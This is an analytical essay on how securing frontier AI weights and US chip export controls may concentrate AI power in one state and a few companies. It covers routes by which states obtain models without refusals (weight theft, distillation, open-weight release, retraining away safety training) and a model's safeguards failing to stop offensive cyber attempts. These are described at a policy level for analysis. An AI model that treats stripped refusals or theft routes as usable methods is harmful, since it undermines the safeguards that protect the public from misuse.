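# Power concentration in the leading state as a side effect of securing frontier AI

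## Why do a model's refusals depend on secure weights and chips?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. In 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some way behind. Two kinds of measure are meant to keep such models from hostile states. Weight security stops outsiders and insiders from copying a model. Chip denial uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, from a foreign state, so that it cannot easily build or run an equally capable model. To the extent that these measures work, they also keep the best AI in one country, with its government and a few companies, and people disagree about how dangerous that is.

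Securing weights and chips also protects a safeguard inside the models. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, including requests to help seize or abuse power. These refusals could matter a good deal, because anyone who wants to take over a state needs many helpers, and helpers can refuse. But a model's refusals restrain only people who have to use it as its developer serves it.

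### Weights and refusals

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a much shorter description of how to combine them, called its architecture. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to produce answers.

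Training a model costs far more than running it, which is why the weights are worth stealing. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides chips, the thief needs the model's architecture, which RAND considered harder to protect than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them.

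A model's refusals come from its weights, as do its other outputs. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of what it should and should not do, which changes the weights so that the model declines some requests. Someone who holds the weights can reverse this with more training, and the model will keep most of what it learned in the main training. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) listed among the main harms of theft that the thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

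Developers already make versions of their models that refuse less. According to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies commonly keep "helpful-only" models, which lack built-in safeguards, for their staff and for safety tests. The essay also describes GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of an OpenAI model that the company trained mainly to be more permissive on security work and offers to vetted defenders. A foreign state that obtained a model's weights and had competent engineers could presumably make a similar version.

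Theft also prevents the developer from overseeing how the stolen copy is used. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once an attacker has the weights, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible", according to RAND.

### Four ways to get a model that does not refuse

Stealing the weights is the most direct way for a state to get around a model's refusals. A state can also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can run, fine-tune or inspect it (the British defence institute RUSI, 2026). Some of these models are now very large. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights, in effect), for release in this form. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American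 government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. The state, or a company acting for it, asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains part of the original's ability, and its makers choose which behaviours to copy and which to leave out. RAND listed distillation as a way to attack a model, although the attacker may look much like a paying customer.

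Finally, a state can train its own model without teaching it to refuse. Weight security and chip denial affect these four routes quite differently.

| Route | What weight security does | What chip denial does |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Closes it, if the security can withstand a state | Limits how many copies the thief can run |
| Open-weight model | Nothing, since the developer publishes the weights | Limits how many copies the state can run |
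| Distillation | Little, since the answers leave through the ordinary service; the developer has to screen and limit customers | Slows it, since the copy still needs training |
| Own training | Nothing directly, though the same precautions protect research secrets | Slows it, and is the main obstacle |

Weight security therefore closes one route. Chip denial makes every route slower or smaller but closes none completely, which is why proposals usually pair the two. On the research secrets in the last row, Thiergart pointed out that a valuable training trick may be a couple of lines of code, far harder to guard than a file of several terabytes, and that it can speed up a rival's own work.

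### How well do companies guard the weights?

The field takes its terms for weight security from a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack a company to reach its model weights, from password cracking and bribery to armed break-in. They estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, then set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined as the protection needed against the corresponding class.

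SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professional attackers who look for easy targets and spend moderate effort on each. A company at SL3 can probably hold off criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should defeat most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and one could "plausibly" claim that SL5 would defeat most of their top-priority operations. A model that a foreign state badly wants therefore needs SL5.

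No company was near SL5, according to the latest public estimates. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants to give American laboratories the option of SL5, judged in May 2025 that most companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both are informal judgements by outsiders, not audits, but they put companies short of SL5 by a similar amount.

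Some SL4 measures are being introduced one at a time. According to the essay, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it allows only approved programs to run on its systems and limits how fast data can leave its network. Because the weights take up terabytes, the speed limit means that smuggling them out would take a long time. In April 2026, however, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to use Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model, though it did not steal the weights.

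The levels also depend on what attackers can do, and attackers have improved. RAND scored feasibility as of 2024 and warned that the scores could change. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that meets the 2024 benchmark for SL3 may well get less protection from it today.

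### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Chip denial is further along, though its progress has been uneven. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, has repeatedly rewritten the rules.

- October 2022: The Bureau restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes, traces the decision to a conclusion in the National Security Council that such chips would drive progress in AI.
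- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rules, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to modernise its military. Sales to companies with headquarters in China now needed a licence wherever in the world those companies operated.
- December 2024: The Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.
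- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the system to the whole world. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China stayed shut out. It also put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time.
- May 2025: The Trump administration rescinded the framework before its main requirements applied.
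- December 2025: President Trump announced that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD could sell China the H200 and the MI325X, capable chips a step below the best, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Before, the Bureau presumed that it would deny a licence for such chips; now it weighs each application. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips first.
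- November 2026: A new rule restricted China's remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. It also required licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

The November rule was a response to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without needing a licence. Investigators suspect that it diverted some of them to China. Chinese firms were also renting computing power from Megaspeed, which the older rules allowed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says the rental ban closes a major loophole but leaves another open, because a Chinese firm's American subsidiary can still buy the chips inside the United States.

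In late 2026 the most advanced chips remain off limits to China, and the class below them is available by licence, at least on paper. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 chips of that class for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The first H200s did not reach China until August, and buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Congress is considering a law that would keep the ban on Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips in place for at least 18 months.

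The official reasons for these rules are military and strategic, though others have found them useful for protecting refusals. The January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. An American lead over China is therefore the purpose of the chip controls, and the side effect is how that lead affects everyone else, including allies and Americans themselves.

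### Whose power, and when is it illegitimate?

A concentration of power is illegitimate when a few people gain or keep power outside a fair process, answer to nobody for how they use it, and leave others no way to remove them. Size or strength alone does not make power illegitimate. A company may sell most of a country's AI, but its customers can leave and a legislature can break it up. Voters can still dismiss the government of a country that has the best AI and the best army. Power won fairly can become illegitimate later, as when an elected president cancels the next election. A company that lawfully builds the best model and keeps it secret is an in-between case, because it has broken no rule but outsiders may have no way to hold it to account.

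"Concentration in the leading state" also runs together three different holders of power.

The first is the state as a whole, relative to other states. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish producer states, in practice the United States and China, from dependent states, which include all others to some degree. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A producer can withdraw what the others rely on. In June 2026, for example, the US government required licences for any foreigner's access to two of Anthropic's models. Voters in dependent states cannot remove the people who make such decisions.

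The leading state's executive consists of the president or prime minister, the ministries, the armed forces and the intelligence services. It grants export licences and commands the police and the army. Courts, legislatures and elections exist largely to restrain the executive, so the test of its legitimacy is whether they can still do so.

The few companies that build the models are the third holder. They have the weights, decide who may use them, and run their newest models internally before anyone else has seen them, with what *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls "little to no external scrutiny". The companies and the executive can cooperate or oppose each other, and a measure that strengthens one may weaken the other. A licence requirement, for example, gives officials unwelcome power over a company.

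Measures to deny AI to foreign states leave it with people at home whom those measures do not restrain. A model's refusals restrict its customers, but not the developer, whose staff can run the model without them, or a government that obtains such a version by contract or compulsion. Weight security does not reliably keep the home government out either. RAND mostly assumed a foreign thief working in secret, and cautioned that companies will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. Chip denial leaves chips with those who already have them. If both measures succeed, they weaken the foreign rivals who might have served as a counterweight. The remaining safeguards against abuse by those who still hold frontier AI are the law, the institutions that enforce it, and the willingness of the holders'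 own staff to object.

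## How far do these measures close the frontier to other countries?

A foreign state that wants a model without refusals can steal one, distil one, download an open-weight model or train its own. Each route takes time, and the state can pick the fastest. Its delay is therefore the shortest of the four:

lead = min(theft, distillation, open release, own training)

The lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. Securing model weights and denying rivals chips lengthen the lead only if they slow the rival's fastest route to that capability.

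### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival would need 2 months to steal the leader's newest model, 6 months to distil it, or 12 months to train an equally good one from scratch. An equally good open-weight model would appear after 8 months. Chip denial would double the training time to 24 months.

| Measures in force | Theft | Distillation | Open release | Own training | Lead (months) |
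|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Chip denial alone | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| Weight security alone | closed | 6 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Both | closed | 6 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Both, and no distillation | closed | closed | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Both, no distillation and no open release | closed | closed | closed | 24 | 24 |

Chip denial alone leaves the lead at 2 months, because the rival simply steals the model. Weight security alone raises it to 6, and adding chip denial to that changes nothing. (In reality chip denial would also slow distillation a little, so the fourth row might show 7 instead of 6.)

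The lead also grows unevenly. The first few measures add months at a time, but closing the last leak triples the lead, from 8 months to 24. A country could tighten its security for years without gaining much of a lead, and then gain a large one from a single step. A short lead today is therefore weak evidence of how long the lead would be under complete security.

Two corrections make the model more realistic. The first is that a thief needs chips for every copy of the stolen AI it runs. A few copies might be enough to plan a cyberattack, but reading a whole population's messages or running a large research programme takes very many. Denying other countries chips can therefore matter a lot even where it adds no months to the lead.

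Second, distillation produces a weaker copy, and the copy is weaker in some skills than in others. It learns from the original model's answers, so it learns most about the subjects its makers asked about and got answers on. A distilled model can match the original in ordinary programming and be far behind it elsewhere, so the size of the lead differs from skill to skill.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, and training material that Chinese companies buy from American suppliers. A Chinese company may use all of these for one model, so nobody can tell from the finished model which barrier was weakest.

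### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, trailed the American frontier in hacking. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested how well it could attack computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the browser up to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for such work when it came out. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws,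 while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model started with a foothold inside the network and had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | well above both |
| Arbitrary code execution, of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
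| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, of 10 attempts | 1 | not stated | 6 and 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do. An ordinary customer of an American company gets a model that refuses much of this work, while Kimi K3, which is free to download, attempts it. For that customer, the American model's practical advantage is therefore smaller than the gap in the table, and for some tasks it may not exist. The full advantage belongs to people who can use the American models without safeguards, meaning the companies' own staff and anyone the companies or the government choose to admit.

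The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the team could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Even so, the difference between zero and twenty is probably too large to be explained by the small sample.

### How many months?

AISI has also measured the gap in time, by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earlier closed model that performs about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested two Chinese models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months before it. On the networks it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of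 2025 AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months.

AISI warned that the result might not last. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen in April 2026, and the open-weight models it tested in July had only caught up with the models before those two. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new and better-defended networks, where Moonshot's October model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while freely available models had become more capable.

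Other estimates measure general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and has found an American model at the top at every point since 2023. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Barry applies Epoch AI's method to hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

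| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and a closed model, hacking, December 2026 | about 4 months between releases, 5 to open weights |
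| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The estimates range from three to seven months, which is fairly close agreement given their different methods. Hacking seems to lag behind general ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out, but it had just failed to take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws. The Decoder, a German AI news site, suggested that distillation might explain the weak result on exploits. That would fit the idea that distillation copies abilities unevenly, since American models refuse many requests for exploits and their answers would contain few good examples. But nobody has shown that this happened, and Moonshot's next model did much better on AISI's networks.

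All these figures compare published models, which biases them in two directions. American companies use new models internally before releasing them, so the real frontier is further ahead than the tests can show, as Raschka also notes. A state that had stolen an American model would have strong reason to hide it, and its real delay could be much shorter than three months. The published gap is therefore weak evidence about theft, which weight security is supposed to prevent.

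### A steady gap in months can grow in capability

The gap has varied much more when measured in scores. According to the ChinaTechNews article *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that the best Chinese models were 9% behind in May and 6% behind in June. The gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record.

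The gap between American and Chinese models then widened. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places in the Artificial Analysis ranking of 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

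Part of the change since January comes from Artificial Analysis revising its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complicated tasks, where Chinese models do worse. Another part comes from faster American progress. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

A gap in months and a gap in points can diverge like this whenever the pace of progress changes. If the frontier moves 2 points a month, a rival four months behind is 8 points behind. If the frontier speeds up to 5 points a month, the same four months are worth 20. So both "the gap has broadly held" and "the gap has widened sharply" can be correct descriptions of late 2026. For the balance of power the second may matter more, because what the leader can do with its lead depends on how much better its models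 are. (A lead may also widen itself, by speeding up the leader's growth and research.)

### Who has the computing power?

Chips are more concentrated than capabilities. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), using the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. 何 also reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but that they are weaker, partly because of the export rules.

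Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records, which works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records probably undercount smuggled chips. They also show where chips are, not who uses them, and American companies own data centres in many countries. This may be why Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for the share the United States and China together control, about 90%, is higher than the 82% located there.

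The newest shipments matter most. Bogaart and colleagues find that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months, and at that rate a country's share of recent purchases soon becomes its share of the total.

The gap is even wider between individual companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times what the Chinese company DeepSeek has.

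China has more serious AI developers than the United States, even though its chips are scarce and the United States has most of the computing power. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and "a rotating cast of dozens" in China.

### Do the chip controls work?

In June 2026 David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argued before a Senate committee that these measures do close the frontier to other countries. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) bases this argument mainly on hardware. According to Feith, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's newest chip was still behind one that Nvidia released in 2022. The gap in quantity is even larger.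 Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States.

As further evidence that the controls have an effect, Feith noted that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek say publicly that a shortage of chips holds them back, and that Chinese buyers go to great lengths to smuggle chips.

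A common objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own industry sooner. Feith answered that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones, which the United States never controlled in a comparable way. In his view, Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022, and selling it chips would only help it get there. The argument shows that controls are not necessary for Chinese self-reliance, but they could still speed it up. Huawei's output so far gives little sign that they have.

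Much of the evidence against the controls comes from the same testimony, because Feith wanted Congress to tighten them.

- Smuggling: Independent estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 run from 290,000 to 1.6 million, counted in units of Nvidia's older H100. The median is about 660,000, or a third of all the computing power in China. In one case prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers there through Malaysia.
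- Foreign subsidiaries: After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months without a licence. The Commerce Department issued a clarification a year later.
- Renting: Until the rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres.
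- Machines: Japanese and Dutch companies still sell China equipment for making chips, as do American companies through loopholes. Feith thought this might be the most important gap of all, since the machines decide how many chips China can make later.

Trade statistics support the smuggling estimates. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is what one would expect if traders had hidden the shipments from Malaysian customs, though mismatched records can have innocent causes.

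If a third of China's computing power is contraband, the controls are failing to stop a lot of smuggling. They still constrain China, because even with the contraband it has about a tenth of the world's computing power.

### How much computing power does a frontier model need?

The more fundamental doubt is whether a large advantage in chips produces a large advantage in models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that in recent years better algorithms have contributed more to the growth in capabilities than anything else. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

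A country under chip denial can reach that number. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If training achieves 40% of that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so doing 10^26 operations in that time takes about 29,000 chips. This is less than 5% of the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

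On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by controlling computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had written of "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov seems right, and those are the models at the frontier.

Chips also matter for other reasons. The final training run uses only part of the computing power a model needs. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, and Kaplan still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes more chips. A leader with seven times the computing power can also use the same algorithmic discovery to move further ahead.

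Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability each year. Chip denial can therefore delay a foreign state's first model with a particular dangerous ability, but it becomes less effective over time. Bogaart and colleagues cite an offline test from November 2026 in which Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but that had not yet reached users. A state that wants to break into browsers this way needs neither a frontier model nor many chips.

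The effect of chip denial on the moving frontier depends on whether American companies keep their algorithms secret. Secret algorithms add to the American lead, but if they leak through departing staff or espionage, Chinese companies can make up for some of their missing chips. Security strict enough to protect research ideas as well as weights would therefore make chip denial more effective and concentrate capabilities more.

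### Why has the gap in models stayed small?

China has about a seventh of America's computing power and is three to seven months behind in AI. This lag did not grow between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, although the gap in chips did, so something other than chips has kept China from falling further behind.

American officials and politicians mostly blame distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in which the Republican chairmen conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They add that American firms help by supplying training data. Feith called distillation attacks the AI age's mass theft of intellectual property and complained that the government had done little more than name the culprits. tilmanr and Schaeffer also single out distillation, because it plausibly has a large influence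 and is easier to fix than the other leaks.

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence give Chinese engineers more of the credit. They say American companies rely on plentiful chips, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may give up some performance. Chip scarcity could itself have encouraged the leaner approach.

Which policies would extend the American lead depends on how rivals keep up. If they rely mainly on distillation, the barrier against it is the weakest one, and stricter chip controls will add little to the lead until American companies learn to stop distillation. Once they do, the lead could jump. If rivals rely mainly on their own efficient research, blocking distillation will add less to it than hoped. tilmanr and Schaeffer suggest asking what would happen if American companies slowed down. A rival that mostly copies would soon run out of new things to copy, while one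 that mostly does its own research would catch up and pass them.

The American lead would probably be shorter without the chip controls, but no public evidence settles whether it would be, or by how many months. Feith's evidence shows only that Chinese companies are short of chips.

### Is it a monopoly?

A monopolist can raise prices or refuse to sell because buyers have no substitute. By that standard, nobody has a monopoly on highly capable AI in late 2026. Three American companies compete to sell the most capable models, and anyone can download a Chinese model that matches what those companies were selling a few months earlier. The House chairmen found such models in wide use across the American economy.

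Among states, the frontier is closer to a duopoly. The United States and China are the only countries whose companies build models near it, though the two are not equals. Other countries are much further behind in what they can build themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, a pace most national budgets cannot match.

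Other countries can use models that are only months behind the frontier, as long as someone publishes the weights. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the delay for everyone else would eventually grow from about three months to about six. They might well stop. The House chairmen describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and believe that China has already begun to exploit that dependence. Open weights can still serve as a counterweight to American companies, but for most of the world this means relying on China.

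"Monopoly" fits the newest capabilities while they are new. From June to October 2026, no open-weight model that AISI had tested could attack a network as well as Claude Mythos 5. During those months, only American companies and the people they or the US government approved had access to that level of ability. AISI regards such a gap as time for defenders to prepare.

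## Could a protected lead become lasting dominance?

In late 2026, the United States leads in AI by a few months, and most technological leads have faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article that summarises a 2026 RAND report of the same name, cites Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which rivals eventually eroded. AI could break this pattern if it speeds up the leader's growth and research, because the leader would then move further ahead every year. In two economic models of how that might happen, the lead lasts only if others cannot copy the leader fast enough, so securing model weights and denying rivals chips could affect the outcome a good deal.

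### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson sets out the simpler model in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can take over people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work.

Economies have grown at a roughly steady percentage in recent history. If two countries both grow by 2% a year, their relative sizes never change: an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. After AGI, a country could spend its output on chips and robots, which are in effect more workers. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

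Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

where Y0 is the economy's size at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the strength of the feedback. At any moment the growth rate equals k times the economy's current size. Suppose that k is 0.02, the leader's economy starts at size 1 and the follower's at 0.5. The leader begins by growing 2% a year and the follower 1%.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
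|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 86% |
| 45 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 92% |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 51 | 98% |

The formula makes the leader's economy infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so at best it describes the period before growth reaches physical limits. But a far less extreme speed-up would be enough to widen the gap greatly. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage at which output doubles every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

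The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Davidson points out that a country could get one by growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

### Trade and supply chains

The table treats each country as if it did not trade. Countries that trade share the benefits of each other's growth, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

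Davidson considers it plausible that the United States could turn a protected lead into lasting dominance. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the American share from a quarter to about 70%. America and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

Dependence on trade could also hold a leader back, because no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make them alone. Davidson answers that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If it cut all countries' output to a third, a leader with 60% of the world economy would still have 60%. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten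 to withdraw to get better terms. And if its economy doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss.

This answer depends on whether the leader loses a larger share of its output than other countries do. If the break cut the leader's output to a third but everyone else's only to a half, a leader with 60% of the world economy would drop to 50% and lose its majority. A country that depends on foreign machines for its chips might well suffer more than average. The argument is therefore stronger for a bloc that includes the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan than for the United States alone.

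### Why dominance requires blocking diffusion

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads from the leader to others, a process called diffusion. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. AI developers copy each other too. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, with one graph of how performance improved with computing power, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also distil models they can buy access to, and copy robots by buying them and taking them apart.

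The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. AI can supply thinking, but production also needs workers, factories and raw materials. Most of these are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by working with them. In Davidson's example, German workers use an American model to learn how to make robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and any that they build, are then in Germany. American AI companies would compete for this business, which could leave much of the profit with the Germans.

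To stop this, the American government would have to ban many sales that make Americans richer. The ban would shrink the world economy but raise the American share of it. It would also hurt friendly democracies, which many Americans would dislike, and it could drive customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort to prevent technological diffusion". He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading state might also make the effort.

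The leader would therefore have to block diffusion to turn a temporary lead into dominance, and weight security and chip denial are a large part of any such effort. Neither is enough alone, because a company with perfectly secure weights can still sell its model's services to a German factory. But secure weights let the government of the leading state decide who gets the technology and change its mind later, whereas a ban on selling AI services abroad achieves little if rivals can steal the weights.

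Denying others the best AI would also slow their copying of other technology. Suppose that AI makes American research a hundred times faster. Foreign engineers without comparable AI would still need months or years to reverse-engineer an American product, and by then it would be obsolete. With AI only slightly worse than America's, they could copy it much faster. How much diffusion to expect after AGI therefore depends on how widely AI has spread. Davidson says diffusion is the part of his argument he is least sure about.

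### Would the winners stay together, and could the lead be permanent?

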